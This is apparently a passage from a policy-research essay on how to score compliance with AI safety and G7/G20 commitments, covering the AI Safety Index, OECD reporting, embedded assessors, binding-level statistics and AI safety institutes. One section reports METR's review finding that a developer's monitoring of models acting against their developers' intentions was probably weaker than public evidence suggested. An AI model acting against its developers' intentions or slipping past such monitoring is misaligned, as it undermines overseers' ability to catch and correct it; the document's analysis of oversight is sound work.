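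The index also isn't strictly a measure of compliance. The experts consider many things that no company promised, including the military use of AI and results on safety benchmarks. Five indicators concern voluntary cooperation. One covers the Seoul commitments, but another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and a third is whether it endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company that keeps all its promises can therefore still lose credit for declining to support a ban.

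The survey has 35 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection. The five companies that answered it also have the five highest overall scores. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given the experts more to reward. Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

Some of the answers show the limits of relying on a survey. The index describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, citing the company's survey response, and describes Meta's the same way. It describes those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. Meta may have done more than OpenAI, or it may interpret "substantially" more loosely. On another question, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. An honest answer like this gives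 a reviewer a reason to lower the grade, whereas the reviewer can only guess about a company that ignores the survey.

### Answering the OECD's questions

In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code, which fulfilled the G7's promise to develop monitoring tools. Participating companies complete a questionnaire covering seven areas, including risk assessment, security, transparency and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not grade them, and each company chooses what to mention and how to describe it.

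Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had submitted substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies, which are based outside the G7, had not either.

Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito's OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the first reports, which came from twenty organisations of various sizes in several industries. Many described increasingly sophisticated ways of testing for risks, including attacks on their own models. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole. Few organisations other than some of the large firms used watermarks or similar tools to identify AI-generated content.

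These findings describe what twenty willing organisations reported about themselves, so they are likely to give a more favourable picture than a random sample of developers would. The reports are still useful to a coder because every company answers the same questions, which makes evasive answers easier to spot and lets the coder compare a company's answers from one year to the next. Journalists and former employees can also contradict specific answers. However, a coder who gives credit for submitting a report is grading participation, and should score that separately from the conduct the report describes.

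### Careful but silent, careless but well documented

Suppose one developer keeps its model weights on isolated machines, lets twelve people use them and tests every model for months, but publishes almost nothing. Another publishes a long framework, a policy on insider threats and a report with each model, but its engineers copy the weights to their laptops and its managers ignore the test results. The second company would score far higher under the White House rubric, and probably higher in the AI Safety Index too, unless someone leaked what it was doing.

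Milder versions of both cases appear in the real scores. Adobe had tested its image generator internally, but it did not earn the mark for internal red-teaming because it did not make clear which risks the tests covered. Meta earned the mark for protecting children by working with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues awarded it even though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. Their rule was to credit steps in the right direction even when a company also took steps in the opposite direction.

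The Future of Life Institute acknowledges much the same weakness. It cannot verify most of what companies report and has to assume official documents are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so it doesn't grade the protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues faced the same lack of information and recorded zeros for eleven companies. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but the zeros are easier to misread as evidence of bad security.

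Grading disclosure is still reasonable. Some of the promises are promises to disclose, since the White House text requires public reports and the Seoul text requires a published framework. A company with good practices also has a commercial reason to advertise them, so silence is weak evidence that it has few to advertise. Publishing a framework can also create a legal duty to follow it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company covered by the law now takes a legal risk if it describes safeguards that it doesn't use.

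None of this helps much with the security of weights or the monitoring of models inside a company, where even a careful developer has reasons to withhold information. Public documents can mislead on such matters, as an episode from October 2026 shows. Anthropic had reported that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR reviewed the report and saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

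METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A coder with only the public report could have reached the same overall verdict for a reason METR did not share, and would have graded the monitoring too highly.

Anthropic had the highest grade of any company in both the Seoul tracker and the AI Safety Index, largely because it publishes more than its competitors. METR's review shows that a reviewer with private evidence can form a lower opinion of even the best-documented company's safeguards. The ranking may still be right, since less open companies may have worse monitoring.

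### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have since agreed to let outsiders examine them more closely. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each will work within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

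An embedded assessor could settle questions that an outside coder cannot. To check a promise to secure model weights, the assessor could look at who has access to them and whether anyone reviews the access list. To check a promise to halt a dangerous model, the assessor could read the test results and compare the date of the warning with the date of the release. If a company publishes little, the assessor could also find evidence in its favour that is not available online.

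Companies can limit how much of this reaches the public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The assessors at OpenAI publish independently, although the company can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. These limits are sensible when a report describes a security flaw, but they can also remove the evidence readers most need. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

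A coder who uses such a report has to rely on the assessor's judgement where evidence is missing. That is still better than relying on the company's judgement, provided the assessor states what the company removed and whether the removal affects the conclusion. The coder should also check the agreed scope, because a favourable report that covers only the monitoring of models is no evidence about the security of their weights.

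The arrangements so far are voluntary and cover only some developers, but this may soon change in the United States. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors publish their findings, coders can compare several companies' conduct with their promises, including companies that now disclose very little. If the findings go only to the government, coders can confirm only that each company hired an auditor.

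## Whether vaguer promises score higher

G7 members' compliance with their AI promises averages about 91%, perhaps because many of those promises are vague and therefore easy to satisfy. If so, vaguer promises should score higher.

There is also a good argument that weakly worded promises should score lower. Leaders who intend to act have little reason to avoid a firm verb, so a weak one may be a sign that they disagreed or did not much care. Officials may also give less priority to something their leaders "stand ready" to do than to something their leaders "will" do.

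The Toronto researchers have studied this mainly through *binding level*, which is how strongly a commitment's verb binds its signatories politically. Coders classify a commitment as high if it uses a verb like "pledge" or "are determined to", and low if it uses one like "reaffirm" or "stand ready".

### Kirton and Rapson's G20 studies

Kirton and Rapson (2020), in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, analysed 5,407 grades that the G20 Research Group had given members for their compliance with 277 commitments from summits between 2008 and 2018. They estimated how compliance varied with eight features of the commitments and summits, controlling for the year and members' economic output. With the other features held constant, compliance was 12.33% higher for high-binding commitments than for low-binding ones.

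In its manual, the Global Governance Program calls binding level the strongest predictor of compliance in this study. But the published results include a larger effect, with commitments that set a specific date having 15.12% lower compliance than those that didn't. Kirton and Rapson emphasise binding level because they find it a more plausible cause, since firm language could give governments a shared sense of urgency. They also warn against treating the effect as definitely causal. Their whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in compliance. Because all members share the wording of a commitment, the 5,407 grades cover only 277 different texts, so the result is less certain than 5,407 independent grades would make it.

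A later study with more data, Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for global governance*, found similar effects for the G20. Stronger language raised the chance of compliance by 37%, while mentioning a date lowered it by 40% and mentioning money lowered it by 55%. These are presumably changes in odds, because some of the other effects exceed 100%. If so, a member with the G20's average 54% chance of fully complying would have about a 62% chance with stronger language, 41% with a date or 35% with a sum of money. Binding language is not among the features that Rapson and Kirton list as affecting compliance in the G7.

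### Recomputing the averages

The manual ends with a table of 29 G20 climate commitments made between 2009 and 2018, with a binding level and a score for each. The 13 high-binding commitments average +0.61, or 81%, and the 16 low-binding ones average +0.23, or 61%.

Differences between summits do not fully explain this gap of about 19 points. High-binding commitments had the higher average at seven of the eight summits in the table that produced both kinds. The exception was Seoul in 2010, where a promise beginning "We are committed to support" scored 13%.

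The gap was similar at the G7's 1996 Lyon summit. Kirton reports averages of 78% for 12 high-binding commitments and 60% for nine low-binding ones, and both figures match the individual scores. (The average for all 21 is 70%, not the 72% he gives.) But two low-binding commitments scored 25% each, and without them the low-binding average would be 70%. In one, the leaders reaffirmed their determination to enforce all UN Security Council resolutions on Iraq and Libya. The verb is weak, but the task was hard and depended partly on Iraq and Libya. In the other, they called on the international community to support an energy organisation for the Korean peninsula, which arguably isn't a commitment under Toronto's rules.

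Other results from the same researchers mostly show smaller gaps. *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton, Warren and Rapson, 2021) makes this comparison for climate promises in both groups, and *G7 France* (Kokotsis, 2026) makes it for G7 promises on energy.

| Commitments | High binding | Low binding |
|---|---|---|
| G7, Lyon summit, 1996 | 78% (12 commitments) | 60% (9) |
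| G20 climate, 2009–2018 | 81% (13) | 61% (16) |
| G20 climate, 2015–2020 | 77% (7) | 67% (14) |
| G7 climate, since 1985 | 75% (54) | 72% (38) |
| G7 energy | 86% | 81% |

High-binding commitments scored higher in every row, although the two G20 rows overlap. Kirton and colleagues write in their introduction that low-binding commitments scored higher in the G20, but this seems to be a slip, since their detailed results and conclusion show the opposite. In the largest G7 sample, on climate, the gap is only three points.

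None of these samples supports the idea that weak verbs raise scores. The evidence that they lower scores is fairly good for the G20 and much weaker for the G7, which has made most of the AI promises that the Toronto group has graded.

### The 35% in the ambition-adjusted score

In March 2026, Kirton proposed a score that gives summits less credit for keeping weak promises. He applied it to the interim results for the 2025 Kananaskis summit, where members had averaged 75% on 20 commitments. He coded 12 of the 20 as high binding and eight as low. He then halved the compliance score for the eight weak ones and combined the two groups according to their shares:

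0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 35 = 46.8 + 14 = 60.8, or about 61%

Kirton also reports the 35% as if it were the actual rate of compliance with the weak promises. In the manual, he calls it perhaps paradoxical that members complied much less with promises that should have been easier to keep. The 43-point gap between 78% and 35% is far larger than any gap in the table.

But 35% appears to be the score after halving. If members had really averaged 35% on the weak promises, the average for all 20 would have been 61% before any adjustment, not 75%. To find the average that fits the reported total, one can solve for it:

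(75 − 0.6 × 78) ÷ 0.4 = 70.5

Half of 70.5 is about 35. The real gap was therefore about eight points, and most of the paradox comes from the formula.

The individual scores give nearly the same answer. Kirton does not list his codes for the 20 commitments, but most of them can be inferred from his list of verbs and the separate averages he gives for quantum technology, wildfires and migration. With these inferred codes, the interim averages are 78% for strong promises and 71% for weak ones, and half of 71% is again about 35%.

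Even this smaller gap depends on one promise, to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, which scored 25% at the interim stage. Without it, the weak promises would also have averaged 78%. The final scores from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen average 84% for strong promises and 74% for weak ones, or 80% for weak ones without the roadmap.

Halving also caps a summit's score. If every member had fully kept all 20 promises, Kananaskis would have scored 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80%. A summit with only weak promises could not score more than 50%. An adjusted score of 61% could therefore mean modest compliance with strong promises or perfect compliance with mostly weak ones. Giving less credit for easy promises is reasonable, but nothing in the data supports counting a weak promise as exactly half a strong one.

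Kirton also uses binding level to argue that G7 promises have become less ambitious since 1975. He finds that 93% of commitments were high binding at the first summit in 1975, 51% at Lyon in 1996 and 60% at Kananaskis in 2025. The first two figures cover every commitment, but the third covers only the 20 that the group chose to score. Among the 21 scored commitments from Lyon, 57% were high binding, so the share among scored commitments barely changed between 1996 and 2025.

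### Problems with coding the verbs

All these comparisons depend on coders telling strong verbs from weak ones, which is often difficult. In a list that Kirton added to the manual in 2020, "support" is low binding but "will support" is high. Few diplomats would see much difference between "We support the work of the safety institutes" and "We will support the work of the safety institutes", but the first would be coded as low and the second as high.

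By 2026, Kirton was coding some of these verbs differently. If he followed his newer list for the other Kananaskis commitments, he must have coded one of two further promises as low to get his averages: "We will support countries facing debt challenges" or "commit to foster a common understanding" of transnational repression. Both "will support" and "commit" are high in the 2020 list. He also coded a promise on quantum skills as high although it begins with "Support initiatives", apparently because "promote" appears later in the sentence.

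The Lyon codes contain similar pairs:

- "We will work with other members to make rapid progress" on UN reform is high, while "we will work for the success" of a trade conference is low.
- "We are resolved to combat corruption" is high, while "We are resolved to complete all ongoing negotiations" on services is low, even though the rest of the sentence sets a deadline of December 1997.

There may be a reason for each decision, but another coder could easily decide otherwise. Recoding just one promise would reduce the Lyon gap from 18 points to 12. The promise, on Bosnia, begins "We support the High Representative" and continues with an offer of legal assistance. Kirton coded it as high, and it scored 100%. The manual suggests that coders can go by the first verb in a sentence, which would make it low. The averages would then be 76% and 64%.

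The G20 climate result is more robust. Three of its 13 high-binding commitments come from one sentence about actions that "will support" sustainable development, growth and certainty for business. If a coder treated "will support" as low-binding, the gap would fall from 19 points to 13. If the coder also treated "are committed to support" as low-binding, the gap would rise to 23, because the Seoul promise that scored 13% would move to the low-binding group.

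### Weak verbs and imprecise promises

Binding level is also a poor measure of vagueness, because a vague promise can use a strong verb. The Kananaskis promise of "taking actions that support biological diversity" is high binding and scored 100%, but almost any conservation programme could satisfy it. The minerals roadmap is much more specific, yet it is low binding because "develop a roadmap" is on Kirton's list of weak phrases.

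Dates and sums of money are better signs of precision, and in the G20 both were associated with much lower compliance. Both expectations at the start of this section may therefore be partly right. Governments may do less about promises with weak verbs, while imprecise wording makes it easier for a coder to find that they did enough. However, promises with dates don't always have lower compliance. Kokotsis reports 88% compliance for G7 energy commitments with deadlines, slightly above the 85% average for energy, and Kirton and colleagues report that G20 climate promises with deadlines of six months or less had higher compliance than others.

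*Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?* (Burton, 2016) found lower compliance with more fully specified promises. The study rated the ambition of 108 commitments from six G7 summits on a four-point scale. Commitments with neither an instrument nor an outcome ranked lowest, followed by those with only an instrument, those with only an outcome and those with both. It found a correlation of −0.78 between ambition and compliance. The 2015 summit at Schloss Elmau had the highest compliance and the lowest ambition, while the 2010 summit in Muskoka had the lowest compliance and the highest ambition.

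Burton judged a commitment's ambition by what it specifies, whereas Kirton judged it by the verb, so this result may not contradict his. The Global Governance Program's 2020 addition to the manual calls binding level "distinct from the ambition" of a commitment, although Kirton later used binding level to measure ambition.

Burton's correlation may also be weaker evidence than it looks. She describes the sample as 108 commitments, but she also compares average ambition and average compliance for each of the six summits. If she calculated the correlation from those six pairs of averages, it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

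### Other explanations for the gap

Even a reliable correlation between wording and scores would not show that the wording caused the scores, because leaders don't choose verbs at random and several other things vary with their choice of verb.

The subject of a promise is an obvious alternative explanation for differences in compliance. In the data that Rapson and Kirton used, G20 promises on macroeconomic policy had 110% higher odds of compliance, a much larger effect than binding language had. At Kananaskis, five of the six digital promises were high binding, and those five averaged 91%. Without the digital promises, the gap between strong and weak verbs in the final scores would fall from ten points to seven. In the G20 climate table, three of the weak promises are explicitly about finance or the Green Climate Fund, and they averaged only 53%. Members may have fallen short on those three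 because they involved money, rather than because their verbs were weak.

Leaders may choose weak verbs for tasks they expect to find hard, and firm verbs for things their governments were going to do anyway. Either habit would make firm promises score higher than weak ones, even if replacing "support" with "pledge" in the final draft had no effect on compliance.

The Toronto group has some preference for promises that are easy to assess, so the weak promises it scores are probably clearer than the average weak promise. Burton similarly suggested, based on her own results, that the choice of commitments could affect a summit's overall score.

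Coders may also set a different threshold for compliance when a promise uses a weak verb. When they code binding level, they treat "reaffirm" and "reiterate" as weak because such promises require no additional action. But when they grade compliance, "new efforts in the area should be made" after a reaffirmation, according to the manual's dictionary. A government that kept its existing policy might therefore lose marks for not doing something the promise supposedly didn't require. This alone could produce part of the gap. For other weak verbs, such as "explore", coders might accept much less, which would have the opposite effect.

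Two comparisons could separate some of these explanations. A researcher could give two groups of coders the same evidence, but tell one group that the government had promised to "support" a programme and the other that it had pledged to build one. With the same evidence, any difference in the grades would come from the coders. Comparing promises on the same subject at successive summits would help show whether wording affects what governments do, especially if only the verb had changed.

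### Separate scores for AI promises

Among the seven scored G7 promises on AI, those with weak verbs did not score lower than those with strong ones. Two are clearly weak, one to continue exploring ways to advance work on AI and the other to sustain investments in AI adoption, and they average 94%. The three that are clearly strong average 88%. The other two, which use the phrases "aim to rally" and "work to ensure", could belong to either group, and both scored 94%. Seven promises are far too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to assume that a high AI score reflects firm language.

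Binding level would also rank some of the AI declarations oddly. In Seoul, leaders wrote that they "strive to promote cooperation on safety research". This would count as high binding, because the manual treats "strive" as strong and Kirton treats "promote" the same way. The G7's promise in the Hiroshima code to develop proposals for monitoring tools would probably be low, like the minerals roadmap. Yet anyone could check whether the G7 had produced the proposals, whereas it is hard to say what would count as failing to strive. The G20's 2023 promise on AI, quoted as "we will work together" in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), could be high or low depending on which of the Lyon examples the coder followed.

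A researcher should therefore record the strength of the verb and the precision of the promise separately. To code precision, it is enough to check whether the text names a product, a sum, a date or a specific action. The researcher should publish both codes for every sentence, mark the doubtful verbs, and report how the averages would change if those verbs were classified the other way.

The researcher should also report undiscounted compliance separately for strong and weak promises, along with the number of each. For Kananaskis, this would be 84% for 12 strong promises and 74% for eight weak ones.

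Reporting the two groups separately would help more for a declaration in which their scores differ more. Suppose an AI declaration contains five strong promises, on which signatories average 50%, and fifteen weak ones, on which they average 90%. The overall average is 80%, which hides the poor result on the strong promises. Kirton's formula gives 46%, which could lead a reader to think that the signatories neglected most of their promises. If the researcher reports 50% for the strong promises and 90% for the weak ones, readers can decide how much credit the weak ones deserve.

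## When meetings and new institutions are scored as compliance

Coders can also overrate compliance with a firmly worded promise. Suppose that several governments pledge to have the most capable AI models tested before release. One founds a testing institute, appoints a director and sends her to three conferences. A coder gives that government full marks, although no developer has yet let the institute examine a model. The coder has counted an output, the institute, as the promised outcome, which was testing before release.

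The same grade would be correct if the governments had promised only to found an institute. The G7 leaders, for example, promised only that their ministers would set up the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of 2023, so setting it up by then counts as full compliance, even though compliance doesn't show whether the process was effective.

To tell whether a sentence promises a new body or the result that body is meant to produce, a coder can imagine that the body opens and then does nothing for three years. If the signatories would still have done everything the sentence describes, they promised the body. Some sentences promise both. If a declaration says "We will create an institute to make AI models safer," a coder who checks only whether the institute exists should report that they graded half of the promise.

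Meetings and new institutions are tempting evidence of compliance because governments announce them, with a date and a press release. ITU, for example, describes the AI summits as having shifted from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". That is a fair account of the diplomacy, but it is not evidence that countries kept the promises they made at those summits.

### The ladder of actions in the Toronto manual

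In April 2020, Kirton added a scale of the "depth" of government actions to the Global Governance Program's manual. The scale has nine domestic steps, ordered from shallowest to deepest. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the imaginary promise on testing.

| Step | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Referring to the promise or its subject in public | A minister praises model testing in a speech |
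| 2 | Giving an official responsibility for it | A ministry names a coordinator |
| 3 | Attending a meeting or joining an institution | The coordinator goes to a conference on testing |
| 4 | Allocating money | The budget includes a sum for testing |
| 5 | Allocating staff, from a small office up to a new department | The government opens an institute |
| 6 | Starting or expanding a programme | The institute begins testing models |
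| 7 | Changing regulations, laws or the constitution | Parliament makes tests compulsory |
| 8 | Changing the cabinet | The prime minister appoints a minister for AI |
| 9 | Enforcing the policy | A regulator fines a developer that skipped a test |

A separate list covers international actions, such as sharing information, ratifying treaties, and joining or financing international organisations.

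The scale ranks government actions rather than their effects. A new institute ranks in the middle, above a budget line and below a working programme. Appointing a minister ranks above passing a law, which would be odd if the order reflected effects on developers. Only the last step mentions results, and by results Kirton means fines and prison sentences.

Kirton assigns scores to only one step, attendance. A leader who goes to a later summit earns +1 for full compliance. One who sends a deputy earns 0, and one who sends a lower official or nobody earns −1. The same applies to ministers and their meetings. This rule is sensible if the leaders promised to meet again, because attending is then what they promised to do. But the manual doesn't limit the rule to such promises, so a coder could score a leader as fully complying with a promise to "cooperate on AI safety" just for attending the next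 summit.

Elsewhere, the manual states that a single action rarely justifies a score on its own, which is a good reason to read the attendance rule narrowly. The scale is unfinished and ends with instructions for developing it further, including checking it against past assessments.

The rules that coders write for individual promises can still give credit for lesser steps. For the Apulia promise on AI at work, attending four meetings was enough for a score of 50%. The manual also gives some value to talk, because an official who mentions a commitment shows that the government remembers it and puts moral pressure on colleagues.

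The Toronto researchers use "first-order compliance" for what governments do to carry out a commitment and "third-order compliance" for whether those actions help or harm the results leaders wanted. Their grades, from −1 to +1, measure first-order compliance.

The manual's indicator of potential impact doesn't measure results either. It weights compliance by the size of the economy, so it would be the same if none of the measures had worked. For the G20's emergency summit on Covid-19 in March 2020, the United States scored 59% for compliance and Australia 91%, but the American "impact" was about ten times the Australian one.

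### Why organisations keep structures and practice apart

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its daily work *decoupling*. John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why such gaps can last. Organisations set up departments, plans and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to, and gain legitimacy and money by doing so. A company may hire economists whose forecasts nobody reads, because the forecasts make its plans look prudent to investors.

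If these structures get in the way of the work, close inspection would reveal the conflict, so managers avoid inspecting too closely and leave staff to sort things out informally. Hospitals, in this account, track the patients they treat but pay less attention to how many they cure. This can happen even when staff sincerely believe that the structure works.

Westphal and Zajac studied share buybacks at large American companies in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The companies were under pressure to show that they could control their managers, and many announced programmes to buy back their own shares. Some bought the shares, while others left the programmes largely symbolic. A coder who counted announcements would have given both groups the same score.

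Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that another form of decoupling has become more common and more consequential. In this form, an organisation carries out its policy, but the policy has little connection with the goal. They call this a gap between means and ends, as opposed to the familiar gap between policy and practice. They expect it where it is hard to see whether an activity serves its purpose. Organisations with this gap tend to grow more complex, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their main goals into monitoring and evaluation.

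Both gaps could occur in AI testing. An institute that has a website and a director but never tests anything shows a gap between policy and practice, which a coder can discover by asking for test reports. An institute that tests dozens of models may still have no effect if developers ignore the reports or the tests miss the real dangers. Its records would look excellent, so the coder would have to look at what developers did.

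### More treaties, no less repression

Human rights treaties offer a harder test than most declarations because they are binding and monitored by committees. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) asked whether governments that ratified more of these treaties treated people better. They studied 153 states between 1976 and 1999 and counted, for each year, how many of six core UN treaties each state had ratified.

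They measured conduct on a five-point scale based on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. A state scored 5 if torture and political imprisonment were rare, and 1 if the government terrorised the whole population. Their model also included the previous year's score, income, trade, population, democracy and citizens' membership of international non-governmental organisations.

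Across 2,058 observations, each additional treaty was associated with slightly worse conduct, with a coefficient of −0.069. Ratifying all six treaties corresponds to a modest −0.41, a little over a quarter of the effect of having scored one point lower the year before. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui examined the six treaties separately, none predicted better conduct. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995.

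This association does not prove that treaties cause repression. It weakened when the researchers controlled for the year, and some governments may already have been becoming more repressive when they ratified. The lack of any improvement is more relevant here. Ratification is a serious step that counts as a compliant action under the Toronto manual, but a coder who took it as evidence of better treatment would have been wrong about many governments.

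The study also offers some evidence that empty promises can help. States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better human rights records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that campaigners use the treaties to press governments, even those that signed for show. If they are right, a promise can matter because people outside the government keep referring to it, and a score based on the government's own announcements would miss that benefit.

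### What the AI safety institutes promised and founded

The first national AI safety institutes date from the Bletchley summit of November 2023. TIME reported that Britain and the United States announced them to give their governments the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models. By May 2024, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the EU had an AI office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

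Leaders made two different promises in one paragraph of the Seoul Declaration. First, they supported efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes and similar bodies. Second, they said they would strive to promote cooperation on safety research and share best practices "by nurturing networks" between these bodies. Founding an institute is good evidence that a government kept the first promise. In the second, networks are a means to cooperation and sharing, so a coder needs to know whether the institutes worked together.

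Ten countries and the EU also agreed an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the institutes used as the basis for their network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, quotes the network's purpose: to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". It also reports that Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not founding members of the network, while Kenya was a founding member but had not signed.

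If a coder treated membership as the test, nine of the eleven signatories would score +1 and Germany and Italy would score −1, which is 82% on the Toronto scale. Giving Germany and Italy 0 instead, because the European Commission belongs to the network, would raise the result to 91%, but neither percentage would measure cooperation.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes opened in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and hoped to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation". In a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency, the American hosts listed the results of the launch, including a joint statement on assessing risks, more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and the findings of a first joint test.

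The joint pilot test is the best early evidence that institutes worked together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept". The institutes tested a single model to learn how to run tests internationally. This was useful practice for testers, but the stated purpose was not to decide whether anyone should release the model.

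### New names and a narrower mandate

During 2025, AI safety institutes began to drop "safety" from their names. According to the online survey *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and its mission shifted from evaluating safety towards promoting innovation. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and Britain as coordinator. The regulatory news service MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

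A coder who asked each year whether the network still existed would have recorded compliance in 2024, 2025 and 2026 without noticing the change. The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, makes the change easier to miss. It describes the network as founded to build shared approaches to "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI" and stresses public trust and adoption, whereas the founders wrote about safety. A coder should grade the members against the text they agreed in 2024 and treat the later description as a new statement of aims.

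The new name, however, is weak evidence that conduct has changed. The staff may be running the same tests as before, and measuring dangerous capabilities is a large part of safety work anyway. A coder who gives no credit for founding an institute should be equally reluctant to deduct marks for renaming one. The score should depend on whether the institutes dropped tests, lost staff or stopped sharing results.

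The network has continued to produce work. In February 2026, it described its new focus as strengthening the science behind evaluation (AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). It met again in Seoul that summer, when it completed its first guidance document on best practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for independent evaluators and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping proper logs.

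In advice published at the same time, the French institute said that an evaluator with limited resources should first establish what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The same advice would suit coders well, as they can look for a decision that somebody made differently because of the network's work.

The British announcement of December 2025 and AISI's account of the 2026 meeting both list meetings, exchanges of knowledge and documents, but neither mentions a developer that delayed a release or a government that changed a rule. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, since announcements about a network are not where a developer would normally explain a delayed release.

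Evidence of changed conduct is better at the national level, since OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute examine their models directly. But those agreements were with one institute, not the network, and they alone don't show whether the institute's findings changed a model or a release.

### Institutions need time

A defender of the institutes could reasonably reply that this criticism expects results too soon. Governments need staff to test models, and it takes time to hire them, buy computing power and persuade developers to cooperate. A coder who required a change in conduct within a year would give almost every new institution a failing score, including those that later succeeded.

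Research on national human rights institutions, official bodies that investigate abuses, supports this reply. The Stanford Graduate School of Education summarises a study by Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez of more than 120 countries from 1981 to 2004. Torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment declined, but only about five years after governments set up these institutions. The decline occurred even where governments had probably founded them for appearances.

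President Suharto's government in Indonesia created a commission in 1993, just before an international conference on human rights, and staffed it with generals. Although critics dismissed the commission as being for show, its members took the job at least somewhat seriously and began identifying prisoners held by the state without a clear charge or trial. Five years later, abuses had fallen overall.

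Later work suggests the same for some other bodies. The Universal Rights Group's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?* describes a study of sixteen Latin American ombudsmen from 1982 to 2011, in which Erika Moreno found improvements in access to education, health and housing.

Cole and Ramirez found no such effect on civil and political rights like voting and free speech. Ramirez thinks the institutions worked best where countries broadly agreed that the abuse was wrong. That is somewhat discouraging for AI, because governments disagree about which risks matter most, though many would probably agree about the danger of models that help people make biological weapons.

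Recorded abuses also rose at first. Ramirez attributes this to better reporting, much as complaints of sexual harassment may increase after an employer introduces a policy against it. Similarly, if a new AI institute encourages companies to report failures, a rise in reports during its first years may be a sign that it is working, but a coder who measured its impact by the number of reports would conclude the opposite.

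Outsiders also cannot observe some early conduct. A developer that fixes a dangerous flaw after a confidential test may have good reasons not to announce it. In a post on what evaluators should share, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible but accepts that evaluators should withhold details about chemical or biological hazards. An institute could still publish how many developers changed a model or a release plan after a test, without naming the flaws. Until it does, a coder should record such changes as "not observed" instead of "none".

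These reasons justify delaying a bad grade, but not giving a good one. For its first five years, a human rights commission that eventually reduces torture could look much the same from outside as one that never does, so a coder who gave both full marks when they opened would be right about one of them only by luck.

### Separate columns and an end date

A better rule is to record outputs, outcomes and impact in separate columns, and to stop giving credit for an output alone after a fixed date. The right column for a piece of evidence depends on which promise is being scored. For example, the institutes' work would go in one column for a promise to cooperate on safety research and in another for a promise that developers will make their models safer.

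| Evidence | Promise to cooperate on safety research | Promise that developers will make models safer |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the network, 2024 | Output | Output |
| First joint test, 2024 | Outcome, for institutes that took part | Output |
| Guidance for evaluators, 2026 | Outcome, for institutes that contributed | Output |
| Two developers give the US institute access | Not relevant | Output; an outcome only if the developers act on the findings |
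| A developer fixes a flaw that a test revealed | Not relevant | Outcome |
| Fewer serious accidents | Not relevant | Impact |

By this rule, there is good evidence that at least the three institutes that led the first test kept the Seoul promise to cooperate. The same evidence should not be used to score the declaration's larger aim of safe AI development. The compliance score should include impact only if the signatories promised it, and even an entry under outcomes does not establish what would have happened without the promise.

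The Toronto manual contains a precedent for the date. In 2009 the G20 leaders promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term", which coders took to mean five or six years. Until 2014, a country could comply while moving fairly slowly. After that, only countries that had finished or would finish very soon earned +1. Those that were close and taking substantial measures earned 0, and the rest earned −1.

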